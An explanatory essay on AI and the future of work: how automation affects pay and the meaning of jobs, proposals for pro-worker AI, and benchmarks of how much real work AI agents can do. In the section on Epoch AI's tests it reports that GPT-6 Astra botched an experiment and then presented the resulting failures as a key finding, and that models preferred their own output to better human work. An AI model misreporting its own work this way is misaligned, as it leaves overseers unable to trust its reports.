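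The damage depends on how much the machine costs to run. If it costs less than 54, it leaves a profit of more than 26, so total surplus rises despite the lost meaning. If it costs more than 66, the firm keeps the specialist, but surplus still falls by the full 12, the largest loss in this example. If AI keeps getting cheaper, many machines should become cheap enough that they no longer reduce surplus, though the specialist still won't get her old job back.

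Pay rarely adjusts at once, because people work under contracts signed before the invention. Gans finds that these contracts shift the loss onto the workers who hold them, up to the size of their rent, which is the amount they earn above the minimum that would keep them in the job. Suppose the machine costs 70 to run, so the firm keeps the specialist whichever of these three wages she started on.

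| Wage in her old contract | Her rent | Her loss | The firm's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| 80 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 86 | 12 | 12 | 0 |

Suppose a worker's job loses meaning that she values at 12. If she earned 74, she would quit unless the firm raised her pay to 86. If she already earned 86, she would stay without a raise, and her employer's wage bill and staff turnover would not change. A firm that pays well therefore has the least financial reason to notice the loss.

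The example also assumes that her alternative job keeps its value. If the same machine lowers the meaning of that job by 12 too, a wage of 74 is enough to keep her where she is, and she bears the whole loss. The firm still makes 26 from her, so it doesn't buy the machine either. Nobody's pay or employment changes, so the loss shows up only in how people feel about their work. Competition for workers can make firms compensate them for lost meaning only while some employers still offer meaningful work.

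### Why a developer would build the machine anyway

The developer of the machine that costs 60 to run could charge a licence fee. The firm can now make 20 with the machine before the fee or 14 by employing the specialist, so it will pay up to 6. It would not have bought the machine at any price if it could still make the 26 it made from the original job. The maximum fee equals the 12 of meaning that the invention removed minus the 6 by which the machine falls short of the original job. At that fee, the firm makes 14, down from 26, and the developer receives 6, so together they are 6 worse off than before. The developer still profits if the machine cost less than 6 to invent.

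The same logic can lead developers to automate the wrong tasks. Suppose the developer could instead automate a monthly report, also worth 100 to the firm, which the specialist values only for its usefulness, at a flat 20. The report costs the firm 80 in wages with or without a machine on the market, while the copywriting pays 74, so automating the report would save more in wages. But the firm would make 20 on the report by using the machine, the same as it makes already, so the licence would be worth nothing. On the copywriting, the licence is worth 6. The developer therefore automates the copywriting, which is more meaningful and pays less.

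Firms that never buy the machine lose too. If it would cost a second firm 70 to run, that firm keeps its writer, pays her 86 and loses 12. The developer collects nothing from that firm, so it has no reason to consider the firm's loss. Economists call a loss that a deal imposes on outsiders an externality, and Gans called this one the "meaning externality" in an earlier version of the paper. That version also distinguished a machine's quality from its public prominence. Better quality adds output, while prominence alone only weakens human work, so a developer may gain by showing off a machine before licensing it. By that reasoning, a persuasive launch event could hurt copywriters even if the software were mediocre.

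Nobody knows how large these effects are. The weight of 0.2 on making a difference is made up. In the survey experiment by Nikolova, Milanova and Wang, people found less or more meaning depending on who got credit for the work, but the experiment varied who had done it, not who could have done it. A gifted new colleague would also raise the fallback, just as a machine does, yet few would say that the firm owes the specialist money for hiring one. The best answer to this objection is probably that a new colleague affects one team, while software can reach every firm in an industry at once. But some of the disagreement is about values, and a person could accept every step of the model and still deny that others should pay for someone's wish to be needed.

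Workers' enjoyment of a task can give a firm another reason to automate it. The standard argument is that enjoyable tasks are cheap to staff and so should be among the last that firms automate. In *But I Like Doing This!*, Gans (2026) considers workers who put unpaid time into tasks they enjoy. An employer who pays by the hour can set a minimum time for each task but can't stop workers from spending as much extra time on it as they like. If a specialist polishes copy more than the firm wants, the firm can limit this by automating the copy, and Gans calls this a containment motive. The motive disappears when the firm can pay one salary for an agreed mix of tasks, so a firm could remove it by changing the contract, without changing the software.

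### Pro-worker AI

Gans models what work is worth to the person doing it, while Acemoglu and colleagues mainly consider what it is worth to an employer. They define pro-worker AI as AI that makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They argue that expertise earns high pay only if it is both necessary and scarce. For example, American school crossing guards earn around $40,000 a year and air traffic controllers about $145,000, although both prevent collisions. Almost anyone can learn to be a crossing guard in one to three days, while air traffic control takes years of study and thousands of hours of apprenticeship.

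Their five kinds of technology differ in what happens to that value.

| Kind of technology | Example | Value of human expertise | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Could rise or fall | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Could rise or fall | Ambiguous |
| Automating | A robot installs the cable | Falls | No |
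| Expertise-levelling | A blood oximeter lets a technician take a reading that once needed a laboratory | Rises for newcomers, may fall for incumbents | Ambiguous |
| Task-creating | Fibre-optic networks need specialist installers | Rises | Yes |

Better tools can lower pay by lowering prices. If electricians install cable twice as fast and the price of installation falls by more than half, each of them earns less. New tasks avoid this problem by creating demand for expertise that few people have yet. In 2018, more than six in ten American workers had occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940. But the new work has not always gone to the people who needed it. After 1980, automation mostly displaced production and clerical workers, while much of the new work appeared in professional, technical and managerial jobs.

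Acemoglu and colleagues imagine three AI tools for aircraft mechanics to show how much depends on design. The United States has 161,000 of these mechanics, with median pay of $79,000. One tool, the Aviation Maintenance Automator, monitors the work through cameras and sensors on a hard hat and gives the wearer instructions, so that "any kid with a screwdriver" can service a plane. Mechanics' pay would fall even if airlines hired more of them. Another, the AMT (aviation maintenance technician) Assistant, needs a trained user. The mechanic sends it photographs, notes and diagnostic data, and it suggests tests and repairs, handles the paperwork and sets practice cases. Mechanics could take on harder problems, but veterans would also face competition from novices.

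The third tool, AMT Liftoff, trains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft. Because hardly anyone does that work yet, the tool raises the trainees' value without lowering anyone else's. It is the only one of the three that Acemoglu and colleagues call unequivocally pro-worker. They admit that such cases are rare, and that today's trainees may well resent the version that makes entry even easier for the next group.

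Ride-hailing apps opened up taxi driving to more people, with mixed effects. Drivers no longer needed to know the city or own a taxi medallion, the licence that many American cities require. Acemoglu and colleagues say that the number of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose by about 60% between 2000 and 2018, but their own counts, 288,971 and 780,371, imply a rise of 170%. Drivers' average earnings fell from 67% to 55% of the average for all workers. Far more people got work that they presumably preferred to their alternatives, but existing drivers were worse off. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, expect AI to dilute many people's expertise in some fields and to open exclusive occupations such as law and medicine to more workers in others.

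### Why firms might not choose it

MIT Sloan's *Pro-worker AI, explained* suggests that firms that use AI to expand what people can do may gain a competitive advantage. If so, rivals should copy them, and the shortage of pro-worker AI should correct itself. Advocates of policy therefore need to explain why rivals wouldn't copy them, and Acemoglu and colleagues offer several reasons.

Economists who doubt that the market will protect good work make their best argument about bargaining power. A firm whose product depends on its employees' special knowledge has to share the profits with them, so its managers gain by making those employees easier to replace, even if the firm becomes somewhat less efficient. Suppose a specialised process yields 110 and its skilled staff can bargain for 70, while a standardised process yields 100 and its staff get 50. The owners keep 40 from the first and 50 from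 the second, so they choose the second. Output falls by 10 and the workers lose 20. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms do aim automation at tasks whose workers earn this kind of premium. Korinek and Stiglitz derive a similar result and suggest the conveyor belt and the fixed procedures of fast-food kitchens as examples. Neither argument needs to assume that managers dislike workers or misunderstand the technology.

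Surveillance gives firms another way to keep more of the profits. A manager who can monitor everyone's typing has less need to motivate them with good pay or goodwill. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a call-centre contractor in Colombia whose AI system monitored employees in their homes, logged them as idle when they stopped typing and sent managers screenshots if they ate at their desks.

AI developers also have reasons to favor automation. The leading AI companies already know how to sell it to businesses, and start-ups build what those companies will buy. Many researchers also treat artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, as the field's highest goal. Acemoglu and colleagues think AI will usually do better as a collaborator than as a replacement because it is too unreliable to act alone, but this argument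 weakens as systems complete more work unaided. They also concede that there is no authoritative estimate of how much investment goes into automation, and they rely on anecdotes. The matches between start-ups and tasks in Shao and colleagues' study suggest that investors neglect workers' preferences, but not that they are biased against workers.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes another market failure, caused by lost consumer spending. When a firm automates, the workers it lays off spend less everywhere, so with ten equal firms it bears only about a tenth of the lost sales and its rivals bear the rest. Falling wages slow automation by making workers cheaper to keep, but in this model they don't remove the problem, because each firm still ignores most of the damage to demand. However, the argument is about lost jobs rather than the quality of work, so it would apply equally if everyone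 hated the work.

Acemoglu and colleagues propose nine policies. The last column pairs each policy with the failure it would most plausibly correct, but they don't make these pairings themselves.

| Policy | What it would do | Failure it would correct |
|---|---|---|
| Health care and education | Use public spending, which covers 43% of American health care, to back tools that support staff | Developers expect buyers to want automation |
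| AI expertise in government | Set up an advisory AI division for federal agencies | None directly |
| Research grants | Fund research on AI that collaborates well with people | Developers concentrate on automation |
| Competitions | Offer prizes instead of contracts with fixed specifications | None directly |
| Tax | Tax hiring and training at the same rate as equipment and software | The tax code favours automation |
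| Antitrust | Scrutinise mergers and stop predatory pricing | Start-ups build for a few dominant firms |
| Worker voice | Give workers a say and limit surveillance | Firms automate to weaken workers' position |
| Expertise theft | Give people more control over AI training on their work | Developers don't pay for expertise they copy |
| Licensing | Let people with better tools do work now reserved for licensed professions | None directly |

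The tax proposal has the clearest rationale, because the US currently taxes firms much more heavily for hiring people than for investing in algorithms that automate the work. None of the nine proposals aims to improve the quality of people's work, although giving workers a say might do so. Later policy work is broader. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) treats "steers" as one of four kinds of response to AI at work, alongside brakes, buffers and shifts.

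### Should governments steer AI towards workers?

Gans finds the definition of pro-worker AI close to a contradiction. It requires a technology to expand workers' capabilities and also raise the value of their expertise. But expertise pays well partly because few people have it, so a technology that gives it to more workers tends to make it cheaper. He compares this with universal schooling, which also spreads expertise, and doubts that Acemoglu and colleagues, who are teachers themselves, really see teaching as a mixed blessing.

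The contradiction goes away if demand for a skill grows faster than its supply. The title "data scientist" dates from 2008, and by 2024 the United States had 246,000 data scientists with median earnings of $113,000. Many more people had acquired the skill, but it still paid well because employers had found so many uses for it. New tasks work this way, which is why Acemoglu and colleagues single them out. They would presumably call schooling ambiguous, as they do other levelling technologies, and that is accurate if the measure is what each group of workers earns. Gans's example is a stronger objection to the label "unambiguously pro-worker". Nearly everyone thinks universal schooling was good for workers, so a policy that favoured only technology with that label would pass over some of the best things a government could support.

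Acemoglu and colleagues' examples support Gans's doubt that anyone can sort technologies in advance. The US Patent and Trademark Office uses an AI tool that finds earlier inventions similar to the one under examination. Acemoglu and colleagues tentatively call the tool pro-worker, assuming that examiners will use the time it saves for deeper comparisons. If examiners just do the same work faster, it may only save labour. Although the tool has been in use for years, its classification still depends on what the office does with that time.

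The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, objects mainly that officials lack the knowledge to pick winning technologies. Its *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) argues that designing for today's jobs could block tomorrow's. Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and still needed tellers, whose jobs had seemed likely to disappear. Spreadsheets led to careers in financial analysis, and satellite navigation to ride-hailing and delivery apps. AEI also asks, as Gans does, which market failure the policies are meant to fix. The unpaid cost is less obvious with AI than with pollution, where companies weren't paying for the damage.

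These are good reasons for officials not to choose individual tools, but weaker reasons not to change taxes. Governments already influence which tools firms choose by taxing wages more heavily than software, and equalising the two rates requires no forecast of which jobs will exist in 2040. AEI's examples also show only that unplanned change can turn out well. It went badly for British handloom weavers, whose earnings fell by two thirds in the early decades of the nineteenth century while textile output boomed. AEI expects higher wages to follow productivity "eventually". But *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, Korinek's account of his work with Stiglitz for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, reports that American output per person has roughly doubled since 1980 while median real wages have grown by barely 10%.

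Gans, who had criticized the case for pro-worker AI and asked what the market fails to price, gives the strongest answer in his later model. An invention can take meaning from people even if their employers never buy it. This supports intervention more than it supports pro-worker AI as Acemoglu and colleagues define it. A government following Gans's model would want to discourage machines whose main effect is to make people feel replaceable, and that could include a tool that raised the market value of their skills. It would also have to measure meaning, which is harder than measuring pollution.

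### Weighing pay against meaning

Korinek and Stiglitz put pay and the quality of work into one calculation. They imagine a planner who chooses which technologies to develop, cares about everyone's welfare and cannot simply move money from one person to another. In the simplest terms, each person's welfare is

welfare = u(consumption) + v(technology) × labour

where u is the satisfaction people get from what they can buy, and v is what an hour of work is worth to them apart from the pay, including meaning, status and control. The value of v can be negative. In the model, people supply the same amount of labour whatever the job is like, so employers pay only for what the labour adds to output. Firms choose the most productive technology and ignore v completely. The planner would give up some output for better work, until a further improvement in v was worth no more than the income it cost.

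In Gans's model, a specialist can always leave for something worth 100, so when wages adjust, her employer pays for every unit of meaning she loses. Korinek and Stiglitz assume instead that nobody can withhold labour from a bad job, so employers pay nothing extra when a job is bad. Most workers are somewhere in between, which suggests that firms take some account of how people experience their work, more for those who can easily leave than for those who can't. If so, the market will protect good work best for people with scarce skills and several offers, and worst for people in towns with one large employer, who are the least able to refuse a badly designed system.

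Korinek and Stiglitz show that the larger a payment everyone receives regardless of work, such as a basic income, the more a planner should care about the non-monetary side of work. Suppose a worker's satisfaction from income equals the natural logarithm of that income. One job design pays 100, and another pays 90 but adds 0.08 of meaning on the same scale. The lower pay reduces her satisfaction by ln(100) − ln(90) = 0.105, so she is better off with the first design. If she also receives 100 from the state, the lower pay reduces it by only ln(200) − ln(190) = 0.051, and she is better off with the second.

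This is consistent with Jacobs's survey, in which low and high earners were about equally likely to refuse an income of 120% of their salary to stop working. The model would predict this even pattern because, with logarithmic satisfaction, a given percentage of pay matters equally to rich and poor. A fixed sum such as $5,000 should still tempt a poor worker more than a rich one.

In the revised *Steering Technological Progress* (2026), Korinek and Stiglitz find that steering technology brings more benefit where social safety nets work badly. As AI lowers the value of labour, the benefit of steering grows up to a threshold and then shrinks, and redistribution becomes the better policy. Any steering that continues should focus increasingly on people's well-being and less on their productivity. Making expertise more valuable may therefore be a useful aim only for a limited time, while making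 work good to do becomes relatively more important for as long as people still work.

Acting on this would be difficult. The 2020 version includes a formula for taxes and subsidies that gives a technology a larger subsidy the more non-monetary value it provides to workers, so someone would have to put a number on that value. A survey like Hackman and Oldham's could provide one, but employers would have a reason to influence the answers once money depended on them.

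### Better pay and better work can come apart

Acemoglu and colleagues say in a note that by "value" they mean only market value, not "intrinsic, spiritual, or ethical value". Market value and these other kinds of value often go together. On a Chinese delivery platform, couriers with hearing impairments received worse reviews because they had to phone customers to get into buildings. In 2024 the platform added a chatbot that converts between speech and text. Their reviews then caught up, and their performance surpassed that of other couriers. The tool made their experience on the job worth more and removed the part of the work that had excluded them.

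But pay can also rise while the work gets worse. In Gans's example, the specialist's wage rises from 74 to 86 because her job has lost meaning, so pay statistics would show an improvement. New tasks, the only kind of technology that Acemoglu and colleagues call unambiguously pro-worker, may not be interesting either. Suppose the specialist retrains to certify that AI-written drug advertisements comply with the law. Her expertise is worth more on the market because few people are qualified, so she earns more than she did as a writer, but she spends her days filling in checklists about other people's products.

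Work can also improve while pay falls. Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* describes a lawyer who no longer has to review routine documents and spends the time on clients' aims and on strategy. That is probably better work, but she may earn less for it if AI brings many more people up to the same standard. Novice mechanics with the AMT Assistant would likewise get to solve interesting problems years earlier, partly at the expense of veterans' pay.

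These cases bear on what compensation workers could accept. In 2017, none of the 41 leading economists on a panel disagreed that the gains from AI would be large enough to make up for lost wages. Stevenson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Income, Employment, and Meaning*, points out that whether societies would actually pay is the harder question, and she expects lost income to be easier to restore than lost status. For example, a transfer can replace the specialist's salary but not other people's need for her campaigns.

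The kind of technology also doesn't determine what a job will be like. Acemoglu and colleagues compare Empowerment Companion, an AI assistant that gives cleaners advice and checks finished work, with Flex, the app through which Amazon hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers. They guess that the two differ little technically. Empowerment Companion's makers intended it to support workers' autonomy, while Amazon apparently designed Flex for central control. Acemoglu and colleagues can't say whether a version of Flex that gave drivers more freedom would serve Amazon as well, or whether employers will find it more profitable to use Empowerment Companion the way Amazon uses Flex.

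## Is full automation unavoidable, or better for people?

Empowerment Companion and Flex are both for employers who still need cleaners and drivers. If AI could soon do those jobs alone, there would be little point in designing better tools for the people who do them, and the marketing specialist would need a pension more than a say over tone. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that full automation will come whatever anyone chooses, and that people should welcome it. They wrote the essay for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy.

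### Will someone build it anyway?

The argument that full automation is unavoidable starts with how inventions happen. New technology depends on older technology, so nobody could build a telescope before learning to grind lenses. Once the necessary technology exists, several people tend to find the next step at about the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium. Ten years earlier, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray had filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day, so we would have the telephone even if Bell had given up.

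Barnett and colleagues then argue that societies can't keep out a technology that offers a large, quick advantage and has no good substitute. The United States could restrict nuclear power because it could burn coal and gas instead, but nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. They consider one generation of restraint on human cloning weak evidence against this, because cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage.

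Barnett and colleagues think AI that replaces labour would offer this kind of advantage. A vacuum cleaner speeds up cleaning, but a person still has to be in the room. A firm with a thousand autonomous robots could clean a thousand rooms at once without employing any cleaners. Barnett and colleagues accept that AI will augment people in the short run, while its abilities are limited, but they expect it to fully replace them in the end.

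In *Technocalvinism*, Drago replies that people have steered technology before. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but built no carts, although they carried goods themselves and could have used wheelbarrows. Governments and investors supported solar power for decades until it could compete with coal. Drago also objects that the inevitability argument is impossible to refute, because its defenders can always say that a technology people didn't adopt must not have offered a decisive advantage.

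That complaint weakens the essay's boldest claim, that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, more than its narrower claim about large, quick advantages. The wheel is Drago's best counterexample, but some historians doubt that carts would have been much use without suitable draught animals. Drago also points out that Mechanize is recruiting even though it believes its goal is certain. Hiring engineers to hasten automation is consistent with that belief, because the essay says people can either hasten automation or wait for others to do it.

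If AI that can replace most workers is possible, someone will probably build it. But the case against designing AI around workers' needs also depends on other claims, which the essay supports much less well.

| Claim about AI that replaces workers | Support from the inevitability argument |
|---|---|
| Someone will build it | Strong, from simultaneous inventions and failed bans |
| It will arrive on a fixed date | Weak, since Barnett and colleagues accept that delay may be possible |
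| Workplace software will replace people by default | Almost none |
| Every employer will use it wherever it works | Only where competitors or customers punish those who don't |

A ten-year delay in automation would take a 55-year-old specialist to retirement, even if it changed little in the history of technology. Software designers can also choose how people use a system that can write a whole campaign. By default, it could show the specialist a finished draft or start by asking about the angle. Governments have often regulated the use of machines they couldn't have stopped. Britain's Factory Act of 1833 limited children's hours in textile mills without banning the power loom.

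Drago wants investment to improve augmentation as it did solar panels, which became cheaper as manufacturers made more of them. He expects tools that help people to improve in a similar way, because individual users outnumber firms that want to automate, and more users give developers faster feedback. (He co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI for individual users, so he also has a financial interest in what he recommends.) The comparison with solar is weakest on cost, because wider use can make the tool cheaper, but the person using it still has to earn a living, while an agent that works alone needs no wage. Augmentation can therefore beat automation only where the person adds enough value to cover the wage. Drago admits that he can't guarantee success and warns that the market for such tools will shrink if too many potential customers lose their incomes first.

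### Cheaper goods and the fear of falling behind

The marketing specialist works for one firm but buys from hundreds, so she gains whenever one of them finds a cheaper way to make what it sells her. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any other transformative technology has fallen, so these gains could be large. Barnett and colleagues expect full automation to bring cheaper goods and medical cures that extend billions of lives. If they are right, delaying automation by ten years to protect the jobs of laboratory staff would harm patients far more than it helped the staff.

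The best argument against worker-centred design is that the public loses the extra output that full automation would produce. For medical research, this seems decisive, because a scientist's wish to run her own experiments is a poor reason to keep a dying patient waiting. The argument is much weaker for advertising, where much of the extra output only competes for the same customers' attention. If a designer makes two fewer campaigns a month in exchange for a better job, the public loses little.

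Workers also need money to benefit as consumers. In an article that Drago quotes, Barnett guessed that AI able to replace people in every task has about a one in three chance of pushing wages below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. Mechanize answers that people could live on investments, charity and government support, and that rich countries already redistribute a great deal even though the wealthy would prefer to keep the money. Drago replies that governments currently need their citizens' work, and that many states living on oil revenue have neglected their citizens. This is a disagreement about politics, which faster automation can't settle. According to Autor and Thompson, roughly 60% of the value added in industrialised countries now goes to labour, so full automation would require another way to distribute that income.

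How much worker-centred design would cost depends on whether it lowers the level of output or its growth. If a country accepts jobs that are better to do but 5% less productive, and nothing else changes, it stays 5% poorer than its neighbours. But if the same policy slows its growth from 3% a year to 2%, it is 22% poorer after 25 years and the gap keeps widening. Barnett and colleagues base their hopes on growth, since they want to automate the industries that produce inventions. Their argument is therefore strongest against protecting jobs in research, and applies less to jobs in hotels, schools or marketing.

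Competition makes it harder for a single firm to accept lower output. The specialist costs her employer $5,000 a month. If the AI drafts the copy, she produces ten campaigns under either set-up, at $500 each in wages. If she writes the copy herself, she produces eight, at $625 each. A rival whose AI drafts the copy can charge up to $125 less per campaign, so the firm may fail, and the better job with it. But competition gives the firm no reason to prefer the design in which she only approves drafts over the one in which she sets the angle and tone, because both cost $500 a campaign. Competition therefore threatens the strong version of worker-centred design, which accepts lower output, but not the weak version.

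A rule that bound every domestic firm would remove the advantage of rivals at home, but not of those abroad. Foreign competition matters more for software than for nursing, because hospital patients can't easily buy their care from another country. Barnett and colleagues warn that any nation that chooses not to adopt AI will quickly fall far behind. Their warning is plausible, but few advocates of worker-centred design propose refusing AI. A country could automate drug discovery as fast as possible and still give its call-centre staff control over how they use their software.

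### How much of a job can AI do alone?

If people still do much of the work better than AI can, firms have a commercial reason to keep them involved. In October 2025 it seemed safe to assume that people did. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 finished projects, mostly from freelancers on the platform Upwork, in fields such as architecture, game development, marketing and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. They gave AI agents the original brief and files, then had three people compare each result with the original work. A project counted as automated if most of the three thought the AI's work was at least as good, meaning that a reasonable client would accept it.

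The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the 240 projects. The projects it completed were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. Some agents delivered eight-second videos when the client had asked for eight minutes, and others drew a house whose shape changed between views. The few successes included sound effects, logos, advertisements and written reports, so some of the first projects that agents could complete were creative. Mantas Mazeika told Tech Brew (2025) that agents couldn't yet automate people's jobs, but that this could be very different in five years.

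In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3% on the index, or about 99 projects. Two slightly older or smaller models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%.

A firm doesn't need a perfect agent to benefit from one. Judges took 11.4 minutes on average to decide whether a result was acceptable. Suppose a firm lets the agent try every project, has someone check the result for 11.4 minutes, and pays a person to redo the failures from scratch. For a project of median length, the expected human time is

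0.19 + (1 − 0.413) × 11.5 = 6.9 hours

instead of 11.5, a saving of 40%. This is optimistic, because the judges had the freelancer's finished version beside them and a firm would not. It also assumes that the agent fails equally often on long and short projects. But it shows why an employer might hand over first attempts long before AI can do everything, and leave staff to check the output and rescue whatever went wrong.

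However, the index tests projects rather than whole jobs. It leaves out work that involves talking to clients, such as tutoring, and work in teams, such as project management. Mazeika and colleagues note that even an agent that scored 100% might do worse than people at such work. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls the newest model "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but points out that using a computer is only one part of most jobs.

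The research group Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Reviewers graded the results by the criteria they would apply to staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, and that a person who had submitted any of the results would have had to redo or revise it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

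In November Epoch AI repeated the exercise with six newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. But models tended to settle for their first attempt at research tasks, and they preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious weakness in a system that has to work without supervision.

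These results and the 41.3% are compatible. The Remote Labor Index compares AI with freelancers on self-contained projects, while Epoch AI applies its own standards to work that depends on knowing the organisation. A score of 82% doesn't mean that AI can do 82% of the job, because the remaining criteria may be the hardest ones, and if a person has to find and fix the mistakes, the task still needs someone who could have done it. Automation seems to happen one task at a time. Epoch AI dropped basic chart-making from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Hong and colleagues say that Epoch AI now partly automates this step in its daily work. Epoch AI's surveys suggest that people elsewhere who use AI at work also still mostly use it for part of a task, according to its *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*.

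Neither test measured whether a person working with AI does better than AI alone. Advocates of augmentation need that comparison most, because a firm has a commercial reason to keep the specialist involved only if she improves the result.

### What happened to human-computer chess teams

In chess, teaming a person with a computer gave an advantage only for a time. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. For some years afterwards, a person using a computer, a pair known as a centaur, could still beat the best computers playing alone. In 2005 two amateurs running three computers won an online tournament that grandmasters with computers had also entered, which encouraged people to think that good teamwork between human and machine would stay valuable. Autor and Thompson describe a brief period in both chess and Go when such teams beat people or AI alone, before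 rapid progress made them obsolete. They suggest that customer service may now be following the same course.

A person who checks a machine's decisions can go from reducing errors to adding them as the machine improves, even if the person checks as well as before. Suppose a machine gets 10 of 100 decisions wrong. The person corrects 5 of those errors but changes 2 good decisions into bad ones, leaving 7 errors, fewer than the machine would make alone. Now suppose the machine improves and gets only 2 wrong. The person corrects 1 and still spoils 2 good decisions, leaving 3 errors, more than the machine would make alone. The person can avoid this by overriding the machine less often, but then also contributes less.

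Chess is an unusually favourable case for machines, since the rules fix what counts as winning. In office work, someone has to decide what a campaign is for and whether a joke is in poor taste. At Epoch AI, Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on tasks that required judgment. But AI already does some open-ended work well enough for clients to accept it, and deciding what a campaign is for takes much less time than producing it. The client might also make that decision without a specialist. Chess is therefore a good reason not to base the case for keeping people involved only on their ability to catch mistakes, though it doesn't prove that they will stop adding value in offices.

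### When automating one person's task helps another

Even if AI replaces people in particular tasks, it may help workers overall. In *The Turing Transformation* (Brookings, 2023), the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb argue that automating a scarce skill can augment the many workers who lack it, by opening well-paid work to them. They were responding to critics who wanted researchers to stop using human performance as the target for AI.

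Their model has a job with two tasks, and output equals whichever task is further behind:

output = minimum (task 1, task 2)

Suppose a job consists of writing copy, which only skilled workers can do well, and looking after clients, which anyone can do. One specialist splits her day between the two and produces a campaign worth 100. Two other people are good with clients but can't write copy, so they do other work that pays 60. Then AI takes over the writing. Each of the three can now spend the whole day on clients and complete two campaigns, worth 200. Dividing the job between person and machine loses 30% of that, leaving 140, and the AI costs 40% of the remainder, leaving 84 per person.

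| | Most she or he can earn before AI | Most she or he can earn with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 100 | 84 |
| First newcomer | 60 | 84 |
| Second newcomer | 60 | 84 |
| **Total** | **220** | **252** |

Total earnings rise and inequality disappears, even though the software does exactly what the specialist used to do. The result depends on how many people lacked the skill, since three specialists would each have dropped from 100 to 84. It also depends on the price of the AI. If its owner could charge 57% of output instead of 40%, the newcomers would earn 60 again and the owner would collect the rest of the gain. The economists leave open whether AI companies will have that much market power.

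Some evidence suggests that automation can reduce inequality. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a software-support call centre where AI suggested what agents should tell customers. The newest and least productive agents improved substantially, while the best gained little or nothing. Machine translation on eBay increased sellers' exports by 17.5%, which helped sellers and probably hurt translators. By contrast, technology that gave people new abilities often widened inequality. Computers and the internet, for example, mostly complemented highly educated workers.

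Autor and Thompson explain part of this by which tasks a machine removes. Between 1980 and 2018, software took over the simpler tasks of American accounting clerks and left them with the difficult ones. Their wages rose by 39% while their employment fell by 32%. For inventory clerks, scanners and tracking systems took over the tasks that had needed training. Their wages fell by 13% and their employment rose by 175%. Computers automated routine work in both jobs, so knowing that a tool automates something tells us little about who gains from it.

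The Brookings paper is right that developers can't protect workers just by preferring augmentation to automation. It also shows a weakness in asking current staff what they want. The specialist has good reason to oppose software that writes copy, but the two people who could join her firm because of it can't be consulted because they don't work there yet. Worker-centred design based only on current staff's views could protect a few well-paid workers from competition.

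But their model measures work only by pay and output. In the example, the specialist loses 16 in earnings and also the writing, which the table leaves out. The newcomers spend their whole day on clients, and the 30% lost by splitting the job counts only as lost output, although people might also mind doing only part of a job. Gans later assigned a value to lost meaning in his own model. A designer who took both models seriously would want to know what the newcomers thought of their new jobs, as well as how much they earned. The call-centre result is encouraging because less skilled agents seem to have learned from the suggestions what better agents would do. That is a better outcome for skill than developers in the Trio experiment had when they let AI write their code.

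### When people stop adding economic value

Much of the case for designing around workers depends on people still having something to contribute. Under the weak version, firms should choose the better of two equally productive jobs, but once AI alone produces as much as AI with a person, the cheapest choice is to eliminate the job. Pro-worker AI needs employers who will pay for human expertise. The argument that developers must keep their skills to catch bad code holds only while they catch more errors than they introduce. And workers can't bargain for better conditions by threatening to leave jobs that machines can do equally well.

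Autor and Thompson are highly confident that in 2030 most adults will work in jobs not fundamentally different from today's, and less certain about 2040 and 2050. That makes these arguments worth acting on for a mid-career specialist, even if they eventually stop applying. How long they apply may also vary widely between jobs. They could stop applying to copywriters long before they stop applying to nurses, whose patients want a person in the room.

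The strong version doesn't depend on productivity, but it gets more expensive as AI improves. If software can run every campaign as well as the specialist can, her employer pays $60,000 a year for something no customer would notice, and only a subsidy or a legal requirement would keep her there. A very rich society might be able to afford either. The harder problem is that people who value their work for its contribution want it to make a difference, and a job kept for her sake makes none. Telling her that it does would be much like offering Mortimer's pill.

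Some activities are protected from automation because people want a person to do them. Computers have played better chess than any human for decades, yet people still play, and audiences still follow the world championship because they care what human players can do. Teachers and carers may have the same protection if pupils and patients value human attention for itself. The specialist who writes advertisements has less of it, because few of the specialist's customers care who wrote them.

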